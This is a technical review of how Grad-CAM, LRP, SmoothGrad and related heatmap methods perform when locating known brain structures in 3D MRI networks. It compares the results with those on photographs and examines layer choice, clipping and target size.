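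Grad-CAM's mean rate is 0.38, far above the chance level of 0.03, but its results are erratic, with four rates above 0.6 and the other four at or below 0.14. Siegel and colleagues write that it "consistently failed" to locate the relevant features, which is true of the putamen but hardly of the caudate.

The lowest rates are below chance. A random ranking would put the putamen in the top three in about 136 of 4,576 scans, while a rate that rounds to 0.00 means fewer than 23. So the heatmaps for the putamen were nearly always bright somewhere else, rather than scattered at random. One would expect this from a coarse grid laid over aligned brains, because if a network's heatmap peaks in the same cell for almost everyone, nearly all the scans count as hits or nearly all count as misses.

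The size of a structure also doesn't explain whether Grad-CAM found it. The pallidum is smaller than the putamen and touches it, but Grad-CAM usually found the pallidum. Predictive accuracy doesn't explain the difference either, since both targets had an R² of 0.74 in the masking study. If anything, the scoring was lenient, because Siegel and colleagues ranked only the higher-scoring side of each paired structure. A bright patch on the right hippocampus could therefore count as a hit for a target measured on the left.

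A researcher studying a real disease has no mask to check the heatmap against, so they cannot tell whether their network is like the caudate case or the putamen case. Because Grad-CAM fails only some of the time, it is harder to rule out than a method that always fails.

SmoothGrad marked the caudate for the caudate network and the putamen for the putamen network, on largely the same people, so its heatmaps depend on what each network learned. An edge detector would give the same map for every target. SmoothGrad's rates are therefore more convincing than they would be for a single target. The heatmaps are also direct evidence that the ResNet-50 networks responded to the target structures. The masking study showed this only for ResNet-18 networks, which are smaller.

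### LRP has a different fault

LRP's heatmaps looked sharper than Grad-CAM's, but they often marked tissue that could not have predicted the target. Depending on the rule set, 86% to 99% of the scans for the short insular gyrus had a false positive more than 2 centimetres from the structure. Many of the false patterns appeared on both sides of the brain, so a reader could easily mistake them for a disease affecting a network of regions.

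The problem seems to be LRP's rules rather than the idea of passing relevance backwards. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each voxel's gradient by its value, is equivalent to the most basic version of LRP and performed well. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the newer rule sets, which researchers tuned on photographs, favour sharp boundaries such as the edges of the ventricles, leave out evidence that lowers a prediction, or magnify the effect of extreme voxel values. They haven't tested these explanations separately.

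The researchers prefer SmoothGrad to Input × Gradient because of what each method assumes, not because of their scores. Input × Gradient multiplies by the voxel's value, which implicitly compares the scan with an image of zeros, and a zero in a brain scan usually means that there is no brain there. DeepLIFT, another method that did well, allows a more sensible comparison image, but the user has to choose one. The researchers used the average of 10,000 scans. SmoothGrad needs no comparison image and assumes only that a little noise leaves the scan close enough to the original.

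### Would any coarse heatmap fail?

Relevance mass accuracy penalises coarse heatmaps. Before scoring, Siegel and colleagues kept only the brightest 1% of each heatmap, which is about 72,000 voxels if they counted the background too. Suppose that only one cell of the final layer is bright, that it is 32 voxels wide, and that it is centred exactly on the hippocampus. After trilinear enlargement and the 1% cut, less than a fifth of the remaining heatmap value can fall inside a mask of 7,000 voxels, roughly the size of a hippocampus with its 2-millimetre margin. SmoothGrad does not have this limit, so a low score for Grad-CAM is partly due to its coarse grid.

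The top-three rule is fairer, because a broad patch can still be brightest over the right structure. But it is also biased, because a region's score is its 99th percentile, so a large region scores highly if a small part of it is bright. The list of regions must include the cerebral white matter as a whole, because it is a target in the brain-age test. White matter takes up more than 200 cubic centimetres in each hemisphere, so about 2 bright cubic centimetres are enough to give it a high score. Almost any broad patch deep in the brain will cover that much white matter, which leaves two of the top three places for the target and all its neighbours. A heatmap that peaks a few millimetres from the hippocampus could easily rank it fourth, and the true positive rate would count this as a miss, the same as a peak on the other side of the head.

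Siegel and colleagues respond that resolution can't be the whole problem because finer heatmaps from earlier layers also failed for most targets. The rates for the caudate and the pallidum support this, since a coarse grid can evidently pass the test. Their pictures also show heatmaps that are both broad and misplaced.

The paper doesn't report how well a perfect heatmap would score at the final layer's resolution. One could measure this without a network by shrinking each ground-truth mask to that layer's grid, enlarging it again and scoring the result like any other heatmap. If the putamen's own mask still had a true positive rate of 0.9, the coarse grid would not explain the 0.00, and the failure would lie with Grad-CAM. If the rate fell to 0.2, much of the evidence against Grad-CAM on that structure would no longer hold. Reporting the distance from the heatmap's peak to the structure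 would also help separate near misses from gross errors.

### Tissue that the network may need

Grad-CAM's highlights outside the target could also be faithful. Each component is a weighted sum of other measurements, so the formula for a corrected phenotype can be rewritten as

$$c = y - \beta_0 - \sum_m \gamma_m\,z_m$$

where $z_m$ is the measurement of another structure and $\gamma_m$ is its total weight. To predict $c$ perfectly, a network has to estimate those other structures as well as the target. The other structures therefore act as suppressor variables, like head size in the earlier example.

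The masking check doesn't rule this out. It shows that the surrounding brain is not enough without the target, but a network could still use the surrounding brain when both are present. Siegel and colleagues are inconsistent here. In their discussion, they describe any highlight outside the target as a failure of the heatmap method. In their supplement, they concede that suppressors are a plausible source of such highlights, but their scoring still treats them as errors. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark that hides shapes in known places in small images, uses a similar rule, under which a feature counts as important only if it is statistically associated with the target or has a built-in connection to it. This rule is reasonable for a map of a disease, but it is stricter than faithfulness, because a heatmap that accurately shows what the network used can still break it.

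SmoothGrad provides the best evidence that suppressors don't explain Grad-CAM's misses. Gradient methods also respond to suppressors, so if the putamen network depended heavily on some distant region, SmoothGrad should have marked it, but it had a false positive in only 1% of those scans. The formula also spreads the correction over dozens of measurements, so no single suppressor is likely to outrank the target. The top-three rule doesn't protect against suppressors by itself, because *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* notes that looking only at the highest-ranked features typically doesn't solve the problem.

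Of the eight targets that appear in both tables, the hippocampus, the postcentral gyrus and the short insular gyrus have the smallest share of correlated voxels inside the mask. Grad-CAM nearly always missed these three, and LRP had its highest false positive rates on them. Of the other five, Grad-CAM missed only the putamen. Perhaps some shared variation survived the correction and the heatmaps picked it up. But with 5,000 people, a correlation of about 0.08 can be statistically significant while explaining less than 1% of the variation, and networks without access to these three structures had an R² of at most 0.04. The pattern also rests on only eight targets, and the putamen is an exception.

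A direct test would blank out everything except the target and retrain the network. If the putamen alone gave an R² close to 0.74, the network could do nearly as well without suppressors. Siegel and colleagues report only the opposite experiment.

### Absolute values, and evidence that Grad-CAM deletes

For every method, Siegel and colleagues took the absolute value of the heatmap, smoothed it slightly and kept only the brightest 1%. They also tried keeping the top 5%, 10% or 20%, or the whole heatmap. The ranking of the methods stayed the same even when they used the best cutoff for each method and task.

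The researchers took the absolute value of the heatmaps because a structure that lowers the prediction matters as much as one that raises it. This works for SmoothGrad and LRP, which keep negative values until that step, but it may not work for Grad-CAM. They made the Grad-CAM heatmaps with a public library, pytorch-grad-cam. A copy of its code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, sets negative values to zero before rescaling the heatmap. If their version does the same, taking the absolute value changed nothing for Grad-CAM, because the negative evidence was already gone.

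This could produce a rate of 0.00 even in a network that depends entirely on the correct structure. Suppose the putamen's cell contributes −4, −3 or −2 to the prediction, depending on the person, and the rest of the brain contributes +3 in everyone. The predictions are then −1, 0 and 1, and all the differences between people come from the putamen. Without it, the network would predict +3 for everyone. But the ReLU removes the putamen from every heatmap because its contribution is negative, and leaves the +3 from elsewhere. SmoothGrad would mark the putamen, because a change there changes the prediction.

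We don't know whether this happened in the real networks, but the example fits the all-or-nothing pattern in the results better than noise does. An easy test, which Siegel and colleagues don't report, would be to run Grad-CAM again on the same networks with the sign of the output reversed, so that the example's −3 becomes +3 and passes through the ReLU. If the putamen's rate then rose sharply, clipping would be the cause, and users could avoid much of the problem by keeping the negative values.

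Averaging the gradients is a less likely cause, because it probably made no difference here. The study used PyTorch, which has a standard three-dimensional residual network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the guide to the heatmap library pytorch-grad-cam, suggests taking the feature maps for a ResNet-50 from the last block before that pooling.

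### One cohort and two network designs

The results are less general than the number of scans might suggest, because all 45,000 came from one study and one model of scanner, and the tests covered only two kinds of structural MRI. Siegel and colleagues attribute this narrow range to the amount of computing required, and leave other kinds of scan, clinical collections and transformers to future work. The targets were also unusually simple, since each was a single structure and few diseases change only one gyrus.

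To find out whether the results depended on the ResNet-50, they repeated the main analyses with the same training settings on a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which layers also receive the feature maps of earlier layers directly. The DenseNet predicted about as well. SmoothGrad again did well, and Grad-CAM and LRP again did badly, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one network design. However, the DenseNet results include only relevance mass accuracy and the overlap with ageing regions. Without true positive rates for each structure, it is unclear whether Grad-CAM would again find the caudate and miss the putamen.

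Siegel and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on 4 August 2025. Its record lists one version and no journal, and no other group seems to have published a reply or repeated the experiment. A follow-up project, described in the University of Tübingen's *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, runs from January 2026 to December 2028 and will compare heatmap methods on more network designs and clinically relevant patterns.

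The more serious gap is that they mention no repeat training runs for the corrected phenotypes, although for brain age they trained three networks from different random starting weights. If a network's heatmaps tend to peak in the same place for everyone, thousands of scans from that network are closer to one observation than to thousands. Their significance tests put SmoothGrad ahead of Grad-CAM with p below 0.00001, but the tests measure only the uncertainty from one person to the next, not how much the scores would change if someone trained the networks again. Retraining might change Grad-CAM's individual rates, but SmoothGrad would almost certainly stay ahead, since it did better for all eight structures.

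*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) tested seven measures of heatmap quality on UK Biobank and on ADNI, a collection of scans for research on Alzheimer's disease. Several common measures were almost unrelated to the clinical evidence, and the network's design often distorted the scores. The only measure that did well throughout was the stability of a heatmap when the network is retrained from new random weights. Stability can't replace a mask, because a heatmap that marks the ventricles every time is perfectly stable. But measuring it on the corrected phenotypes would show whether Grad-CAM always misses the putamen or missed it only in the network that Siegel and colleagues trained. This would require retraining the network, which takes about two days per run for a ResNet-18 on one of these targets.

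## Whether an earlier layer gives a better map

If the final layer's grid is too coarse for a hippocampus, computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer gives a map with smaller cells, but a strong response in that layer doesn't show that the tissue there mattered to the output. Earlier layers respond to simple patterns, such as edges, that occur all over an image, and the output depends on how later layers combine them.

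In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps as a starting point for outlining objects. The result missed some bicycles, probably because a 14 × 14 grid is too coarse for such thin shapes. But earlier layers gave worse heatmaps. In a 200-layer residual network, heatmaps from the last group of layers, which all share one grid size, showed where the cat and the dog were. Heatmaps from earlier groups, with finer grids, did not. Networks with 18 and 50 layers gave much the same results. These are example pictures without error rates for each layer, so we can't tell from them how often an earlier layer would have done better. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023), however, concludes from later work that early feature maps do contain finer information about the object, along with more noise.

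### A finer layer on Alzheimer's scans

In *Visual Explanations From Deep 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018) got usable heatmaps from an earlier layer of a three-dimensional network. They had scans from 47 people with Alzheimer's disease and 56 healthy people, and each scan was 110 voxels along every side. They set aside eight scans, five of them from patients, for examining heatmaps, and used the other 95 to train and test their networks. A network modelled on VGG classified 77% of people correctly and a residual network 79%. The researchers took the absolute value of the weighted sum instead of applying the ReLU, so their heatmaps show evidence for either diagnosis.

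The VGG-style network reduced each scan to 3 × 3 × 3 cells, and its heatmap was so uninformative that Yang and colleagues left it out of the scoring. An earlier layer of the same network highlighted part of the lateral ventricle. The residual network's final layer had 14 × 14 × 14 cells, each about 8 voxels wide. An intermediate layer had 55 × 55 × 55 cells, each 2 voxels wide. The heatmaps from both layers marked most of the ventricle and the cortex, but the finer one followed them more accurately.

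Yang and colleagues scored the heatmaps for the eight scans against software outlines of the cortex, lateral ventricles and hippocampus, which doctors consider important in Alzheimer's disease. Precision is the share of highlighted voxels that lie in these regions, and recall is the share of the regions that the heatmap highlights. When only the brightest voxels counted as highlighted, the finer heatmap had high precision. Lowering the threshold to cover more of the regions reduced the precision of every method.

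These scores are a loose measure of plausibility. The cortex alone makes up more than a third of the brain, so even voxels picked at random inside the brain would have fairly high precision. Yang and colleagues say the Grad-CAM heatmaps mark the ventricle and cortex, but don't mention the hippocampus, the smallest of the three regions.

A plausible heatmap is weak evidence that a network classifies well. To get a finer CAM heatmap, Yang and colleagues also removed the later layers of the residual network, added global average pooling and retrained it. Its accuracy fell to 58.5%, compared with about 56% for calling everyone healthy, though its scores still separated patients from healthy people to some extent (0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its heatmap marked the ventricle and most of the cortex, which they thought matched how human experts work. They were more cautious about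 Grad-CAM at earlier layers, and warned that later layers can change the pattern of activity, so a heatmap from an earlier layer may not show where the network's evidence came from.

### Four layers of the same brain networks

Siegel and colleagues provide a much better test, because their networks had to use a known structure. They computed Grad-CAM at the end of each of the four groups of layers in ResNet-50. The networks and scans stayed the same, so only the choice of layer can explain the differences. The table gives true positive rates, and a random ranking would score about 0.03. The cell widths and theoretical receptive fields are calculated assuming that the network shrinks all three axes equally.

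| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Final layer (group 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell width | 4 mm | 8 mm | 16 mm | 32 mm |
| Width of receptive field | 35 mm | 91 mm | 267 mm | 427 mm |
| Pallidum | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Putamen | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Caudate | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Hippocampus | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Short insular gyrus | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
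| Postcentral gyrus | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Orbital gyrus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Gyrus rectus | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The average gets worse with every step towards a finer grid, and in group 1 it is no better than chance. Siegel and colleagues also found that heatmaps from groups 1 and 2 looked diffuse and had lower relevance mass accuracy than those from the later groups on all tasks but one. Fine grids normally score higher on that measure, so low resolution can't be the only reason Grad-CAM fails.

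Smaller cells may be the main reason the map improved for some structures. The hippocampus's score rose from 0.06 to 0.65 when the volume of a cell shrank from 33 cubic centimetres to about 4, roughly the size of the hippocampus. The pallidum's score also rose. But the caudate's fell from 0.84 to 0.08 and the orbital gyrus's from 0.68 to 0.04, and it is hard to see how smaller cells alone could have caused those drops. Moving to an earlier layer also changes the features, the weights, and which totals the ReLU removes, and the experiment can't separate these effects from that of cell size.

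The caudate result is a particular problem for users of Grad-CAM because a researcher who chose group 3 would nearly always have concluded that the network ignored the caudate, even though the network used the same tissue whichever layer the heatmap came from.

Even if the best layer for each structure were known, Grad-CAM's mean rate would be only 0.52, about half of SmoothGrad's. The rate would be 0.28 for the putamen and 0.14 for the postcentral gyrus, and Grad-CAM would find the short insular gyrus in no more than 4% of scans, whichever layer was used.

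### What averaging discards before the final layer

Averaging the derivatives is harmless directly before global average pooling, but not at an earlier layer. Let $A^j$ be a feature map in the second-to-last layer. The last layer filters it with a stride of 1, applies a ReLU and passes the result to global average pooling and a linear layer. The derivative of the score at cell $p$ of this map is

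$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^j_p} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k \sum_q s^k_q\, f^{kj}_{qp}$$

where $f^{kj}_{qp}$ is the filter weight that connects cell $p$ to cell $q$ of the last layer's map $k$, and $w_k$ is the linear layer's weight for that map. The switch $s^k_q$ is 1 if the ReLU let the value at $q$ through and 0 if it cut the value off. If every switch were 1, the derivative would be the same everywhere except near the border. In a real scan some switches are 0, so the derivative varies from place to place and contains information about which places mattered.

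Suppose an early feature map responds to edges, with values of 5 at the ventricle wall, 3 in the cortex, 2 at the hippocampus and 0 in white matter. Later layers respond only to the hippocampus, so the derivatives are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by their mean, 0.25, which gives 1.25, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The heatmap is brightest at the ventricle wall because the strongest edge is there. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own derivative, which gives 0, 0, 2 and 0.

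Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured how much of the derivatives in their two-dimensional networks a single spatial pattern can capture. The best possible pattern accounted for 30 to 35% of the sum of squares. Grad-CAM also uses one pattern for all feature maps, but a flat one, so it could capture no more than that and discarded at least 65%. Not all of the discarded part is useful, since derivatives also contain noise.

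Averaging could partly explain the poor results in groups 1 to 3, but nobody has shown this for the brain networks. Siegel and colleagues suggest instead that activity in early layers is too noisy and fragmented to give a meaningful heatmap. Running HiResCAM at group 3 of the same networks could help decide between the two explanations. If the caudate's rate rose from 0.08 to about 0.84, averaging would be the main cause.

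### Choosing a layer without a known answer

Researchers often choose an earlier layer simply to get a sharper picture. Andrianos, Kostopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Free Preoperative 3D MRI Classification of Low-Grade Versus High-Grade Glioma*, trained a three-dimensional network on scans from 1,194 patients. They considered its final convolutional layer, at 15 × 15 × 11 cells, too coarse to display over the scan, so they used the layer before it. In 82 patients from one of 15 training runs, the brightest parts of the heatmaps overlapped the tumour outlines with a mean Dice coefficient of 0.67.

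That is a respectable overlap, but Andrianos and colleagues don't report the figure for the final layer, so it doesn't show that the earlier layer was better. Their network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so a heatmap computed directly before the pooling would have shown each cell's exact contribution to the score, apart from clipping. Grad-CAM only approximates those contributions one layer earlier. Computing both heatmaps for the same 82 patients would have taken little extra work.

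Choosing the layer after looking at the heatmaps is riskier. Suppose a network doesn't use the hippocampus, but the heatmap from each of four layers has a 10% chance of highlighting it by accident. If those chances are independent, at least one heatmap will highlight it 34% of the time. A researcher who expects to see the hippocampus will probably pick that heatmap and regard the others as noisy. The final layer is itself popular partly because of how its heatmaps look, since Selvaraju and colleagues observed that the deepest layer often gave the best-looking ones.

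A researcher can avoid this by fixing the layer before seeing any heatmaps, or by publishing the heatmaps from every layer. A layer chosen by testing on a different target with a known answer can still fail on the target of interest. In the UK Biobank networks, a researcher testing on the pallidum would have chosen group 3, which failed on the neighbouring caudate.

### Methods designed for earlier layers

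*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) notes that most relatives of Grad-CAM can't produce useful heatmaps at early layers, and names LayerCAM as an exception. LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight. In the notation of *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applied it to recordings of speech, the weight and the heatmap are

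$$w^{kc}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad S^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w^{kc}_{ij}A^k_{ij}\right)$$

In the edge example, LayerCAM leaves the ventricle wall dark and marks the hippocampus. But its heatmaps barely change when the classifier's weights are replaced with random ones, and because it weights each cell separately, noise in the derivatives carries into the heatmap. *Poly-CAM* (2022) avoids that noise by combining feature maps from several layers without using derivatives.

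SVD-Fusion CAM, the method that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose, is a compromise between averaging the derivatives and keeping all of them. It arranges the derivatives in a table $G$ with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Singular value decomposition then splits this table into simple patterns, each the product of a spatial map $u_i$ and a set of feature-map weights $v_i$, and the method keeps the $k$ strongest:

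$$\widehat G_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$. Each column of $\widehat G_k$ gives one feature map a separate weight for every cell. As in HiResCAM, the method multiplies each feature map by its weights, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. It repeats this at a second layer with a finer grid, then enlarges and blends the two heatmaps. For brain MRI slices, it kept three patterns and gave equal weight to the heatmaps from the 8 × 8 and 30 × 30 grids.

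Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also blended two layers of SVD-Grad-CAM to test whether the second layer helps by itself. SVD-Grad-CAM is an older method that, like Grad-CAM, reduces each feature map's derivatives to one weight. Hits are from the pointing game, and a lift of 1 is chance level.

| Method | Hits, MRI slices | Lift, MRI slices | Hits, photographs | Lift, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
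| One weight per map, deepest layer | 20.5% | 1.63 | 90.0% | 1.54 |
| One weight per map, two layers | 18.7% | 1.47 | 90.5% | 1.46 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, deepest layer | 25.8% | 2.19 | 91.2% | 1.72 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 2.31 | 94.7% | 1.71 |

Adding the finer layer made the results on MRI slices slightly worse when each map had a single weight, but raised the number of hits by two thirds when each cell had its own weight. This supports the idea that averaging loses information an earlier layer could contribute, at least in two-dimensional networks. The gain was largest for pituitary tumours, which on average fill less than one cell of the 8 × 8 grid. Grad-CAM hit 1.3% of them, while SVD-Fusion CAM hit 7.3% with the deepest layer and 27.7% with both layers.

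Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also suggest adding a finer layer when the target in a flat image covers fewer than four cells. An enlarged heatmap peaks at the centre of a cell, and a target is only sure to contain such a centre if it spans two cells in each direction. On photographs, the second layer began to improve overlap and relevance mass accuracy once the object covered fewer than about 3.3 to 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four.

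By the same argument, an object in a volume needs to fill eight cells. A glioma 5 centimetres across would fill about 16 cells of Andrianos and colleagues' final layer, so by this rule they had no need to use an earlier one. In Siegel and colleagues' ResNet-50, a hippocampus fills about 0.1 cells of the final layer, 0.9 in group 3, 7 in group 2 and 55 in group 1. Yet Grad-CAM found the hippocampus far more often in group 3 than in the two finer groups. Having enough cells makes good localisation possible but doesn't guarantee it, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also stress. In their data, gliomas and meningiomas, another kind of brain tumour, filled similar numbers of cells, but SVD-Fusion CAM hit 24% of the gliomas and 75% of the meningiomas.

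Adding the finer layer also did not clearly improve faithfulness. On MRI slices, the insertion score barely changed (0.845 to 0.847, where higher is better) and the deletion score worsened from 0.453 to 0.510, although deletion is an unreliable test on such images.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested SVD-Fusion CAM only on photographs and single MRI slices. They also ran LayerCAM only at the deepest layer, which is not what it was designed for, so their comparison doesn't show how well it works at earlier layers. Siegel and colleagues tested neither method. Both methods could run on a three-dimensional network with little change, and the corrected phenotypes would be a good test, particularly the caudate at group 3. For targets like these, both methods would need to keep negative totals, and LayerCAM would also need to keep negative derivatives. Otherwise they could delete the correct structure,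 as Grad-CAM can.

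## Why Grad-CAM scores better on photographs than on brain scans

Siegel and colleagues also tested their heatmap methods on photographs, and the ranking reversed. Grad-CAM and LRP scored well, while SmoothGrad, the best method on brain scans, did less well. The team attributes this to a domain mismatch, meaning that Grad-CAM and LRP rely on properties of photographs that brain scans lack. The reversal shows that a good score on photographs doesn't guarantee one on brain scans. It is much weaker evidence for the team's explanation, because the two tests differed in many other ways.

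### The test on ImageNet

For the photographs, Siegel and colleagues used a two-dimensional ResNet-50 with publicly available ImageNet weights. They started with 12,419 pictures in which the main object was outlined, and removed those where the object covered more than half the picture, because it would have been too easy to hit. This left 7,769. Each heatmap explained the score for the correct class, and they graded it by relevance mass accuracy, as they did for the brain scans. Their chart again rescales the scores, so it shows how the methods compare but not how accurate each one was.

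Their explanation starts with how a network recognises an object. Early layers respond to edges, later ones to parts such as wheels or ears, and the last ones to whole objects. Grad-CAM uses the last layer, so it works if the network represents the target there. Many features in brain scans aren't built up from parts in this way. A white matter lesion, for instance, is little more than a group of unusually bright voxels, which an early layer could detect. Targets in brain scans are also often small and low in contrast, and distant regions vary together.

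They suspect that LRP does worse on brain scans because its newer rules favour sharp edges, while the boundary of a structure deep in the brain is often a gradual change in brightness.

### Are lesions too simple for the final layer?

The lesion example is less convincing than it looks. The network predicted lesion volume with an R² of 0.93, and it computed that prediction entirely from the last set of feature maps, which Grad-CAM uses. Even if those maps are simple, they must contain accurate information about the lesions.

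The network may not keep the evidence for a lesion in the cell above it. If the network averages its cells, contributions of 3 and 0 from two cells give the same prediction as 0 and 3, so training doesn't directly reward it for keeping the evidence in place. The same is true for photographs, but a shift of one cell matters less there because the evidence will often still lie inside an object that fills ten cells. On a brain scan, the same shift moves the evidence outside a hippocampus that fills a tenth of a cell.

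Grad-CAM can also find small bright spots in three-dimensional brain scans. *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks* describes networks that count enlarged perivascular spaces, fluid-filled gaps up to 3 millimetres across that surround blood vessels. The researchers compared the heatmaps' peaks with an expert's marks in 1,000 scans. The scores below combine the share of spaces found with the number of false alarms, and higher is better. The last column uses the scan's own brightness as the heatmap.

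| Region | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient | Brightness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midbrain | 79.8 | 84.5 | 87.1 |
| Hippocampi | 80.1 | 71.5 | 8.3 |
| Basal ganglia | 70.6 | 73.5 | 61.7 |
| Centrum semiovale | 51.5 | 31.9 | 4.7 |
| Average | 70.5 | 65.4 | 40.5 |

Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient in the two regions where other bright structures made brightness alone nearly useless. So the combination of brain data, a third dimension, tiny targets and a numerical output is not enough to make Grad-CAM fail.

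This network was far shallower than a ResNet-50. It had one pooling step, so its heatmap had half the scan's resolution. By the receptive-field rule, each heatmap cell depended on only 14 voxels along each axis, about 7 millimetres within a slice. The network also passed a half-size copy of the scan straight to its last layers, which may have made bright spots easier to find. The result fits the part of Siegel and colleagues' explanation about deep, coarse layers, but contradicts the idea that simple features are a problem in themselves.

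### What else differed between the two tests

| | Photographs | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Score for one of 1,000 classes | Usually one measurement |
| Network | 2D, with public weights | 3D, trained for each target |
| Position of the target | Varies | Nearly fixed, except for lesions |
| Negative values | Set to zero | Made positive |
| Smoothing of the heatmap | None described | 4 mm |
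| Part of the heatmap kept | Brightest 5% | Brightest 1% |
| Correct region | Outline of the object | Brain structure or lesions |

Siegel and colleagues ran checks that make some of these differences unlikely causes. When they chose the best cutoff for each method and task, the scores hardly changed on either kind of image, so the difference between the 5% and 1% cutoffs doesn't matter much. Grad-CAM also did badly on brain scans with a DenseNet-121, so the ResNet design isn't the sole cause, though they didn't test the DenseNet on photographs.

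Poor predictions can't be the cause either, because the lesion network was very accurate and Grad-CAM still failed on it. Shared variation between distant regions probably doesn't explain the single-structure results, because the corrected phenotypes exclude most of it.

The correct regions are also better supported by evidence for the brain scans than for the photographs. The masking experiments showed that tissue far from the target structure couldn't predict most of the corrected phenotypes by itself, but nobody checked that the ImageNet network relied on the outlined objects. Image classifiers can use the background, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* cites earlier work in which they failed to recognise a cow on a beach. SmoothGrad may have scored lower on photographs because it correctly marked background that the network used.

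### Predicting a number and discarding negative evidence

Networks that predict a number don't necessarily give worse heatmaps than networks that classify. The perivascular-space researchers also trained networks on grids of handwritten digits, some to count how often a given digit appeared and others to decide only whether it appeared. The counting networks' heatmaps generally located the digits better. Siegel and colleagues report that Grad-CAM failed throughout their set of brain tasks, including the two artificial diseases, which are classification tasks.

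However, the artificial diseases don't show whether clipping is the cause. Each of those networks had a single output score, positive for patients and negative for healthy people, and about three quarters of the participants were healthy. In most scans, Grad-CAM was therefore probably explaining a negative score, and the ReLU can delete much of the evidence behind a negative score. On photographs, Siegel and colleagues explained the score of the correct class, which training increases.

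The corrected phenotypes have a similar problem. Siegel and colleagues rescaled each one to a mean of zero, so about half of the predictions should be negative. If clipping were the only fault and a structure's evidence had the same sign as the prediction, Grad-CAM would find each structure in about half the scans. The actual rates range from 0.00 to 0.84, so either there is another cause or the evidence from some structures has the same sign in nearly everyone.

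Clipping can leave a Grad-CAM heatmap zero everywhere. This happened to some heatmaps on the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, and the researchers had to exclude them.

The treatment of negative values may also have lowered SmoothGrad's scores on photographs. A gradient is negative where a brighter pixel would lower the network's output score, so a dog's dark nose could have negative values because the network uses it. Gradient heatmaps therefore usually show absolute values. Siegel and colleagues used absolute values for brain scans, but for photographs they added up the three colour channels and discarded negative totals. They also describe smoothing the brain heatmaps but not the photograph heatmaps, and smoothing helps speckled heatmaps most. Neither difference should affect Grad-CAM much, because its heatmaps are already smooth and have no negative values.

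Part of the reversal could therefore come from the scoring. If negative values were equally common inside and outside the objects, though, discarding them would have lowered SmoothGrad's score only slightly. To check, one could score the same 7,769 photographs again with absolute values and smoothing, which requires no training.

### Target size

Target size is the strongest alternative to Siegel and colleagues' explanation, partly because relevance mass accuracy depends heavily on it. The brightest 5% of a photograph's heatmap covers about 2,500 pixels, or two and a half cells of the final layer. An object that fills a fifth of the picture is four times as large, so the whole bright area can fit inside it, giving a score of 1. The brightest 1% of a brain heatmap also covers about two cells, but even a perfectly centred patch has less than a fifth of its value inside the hippocampus. Grad-CAM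 would therefore score far better on photographs even if it put its peak in the right place on both kinds of image.

CLEVR-XAI tests heatmaps on small objects outside medical imaging. A network answered questions such as what colour a certain sphere is, in pictures of three to ten shapes on a plain grey surface. The images are flat, the objects have sharp edges, and the network chose one of 28 answers. If Grad-CAM only needed photograph-like images, it should have done well here. On questions about colour, its relevance mass accuracy was 0.09, compared with 0.87 for LRP. For an object of N pixels, the benchmark also measures what share of the heatmap's N brightest pixels lie on the object. Grad-CAM's share rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the object covered more than 1,000 pixels.

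LRP's success here suggests that the two methods fail on brain scans for different reasons. LRP did well on small targets with sharp edges, which fits the suspicion that its rules favour edges. Grad-CAM did badly despite the sharp edges. The network in this test compared pairs of places in the image, so averaging the derivatives may have added to Grad-CAM's errors.

Tests on tumours by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also suggest that size matters, because Grad-CAM's large disadvantage on MRI slices disappeared once the score accounted for target size.

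However, size doesn't explain which brain structures Grad-CAM found. Siegel and colleagues divided eight of their targets into a smaller and a larger group, each with one target of every type. Grad-CAM's true positive rate averages 0.54 for the smaller group (pallidum, caudate, short insular gyrus and gyrus rectus) and 0.22 for the larger one (putamen, hippocampus, postcentral gyrus and orbital gyrus). Size also doesn't explain a peak in the wrong part of the brain, which could result from clipping or from evidence that has moved to another cell.

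### Contrast

The lateral ventricles and the brain stem are large and stand out clearly, so they should suit methods designed for photographs. LRP did disproportionately well on large, distinct shapes such as the ventricles, though it still marked unrelated tissue. Siegel and colleagues describe no such improvement for Grad-CAM. Because these two targets differ from the others in both contrast and size, we can't separate the effects of the two. The brain stem is also a poor test because a network could partly predict its corrected volume from the rest of the brain.

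Two other results make low contrast an unlikely main cause of Grad-CAM's failures. White matter lesions are bright on the scans that Siegel and colleagues used, but Grad-CAM missed them. Grad-CAM's average true positive rate was also 0.65 for the two targets based on cortical area but only 0.07 for the two based on cortical thickness, although both are measurements of the same thin layer of tissue.

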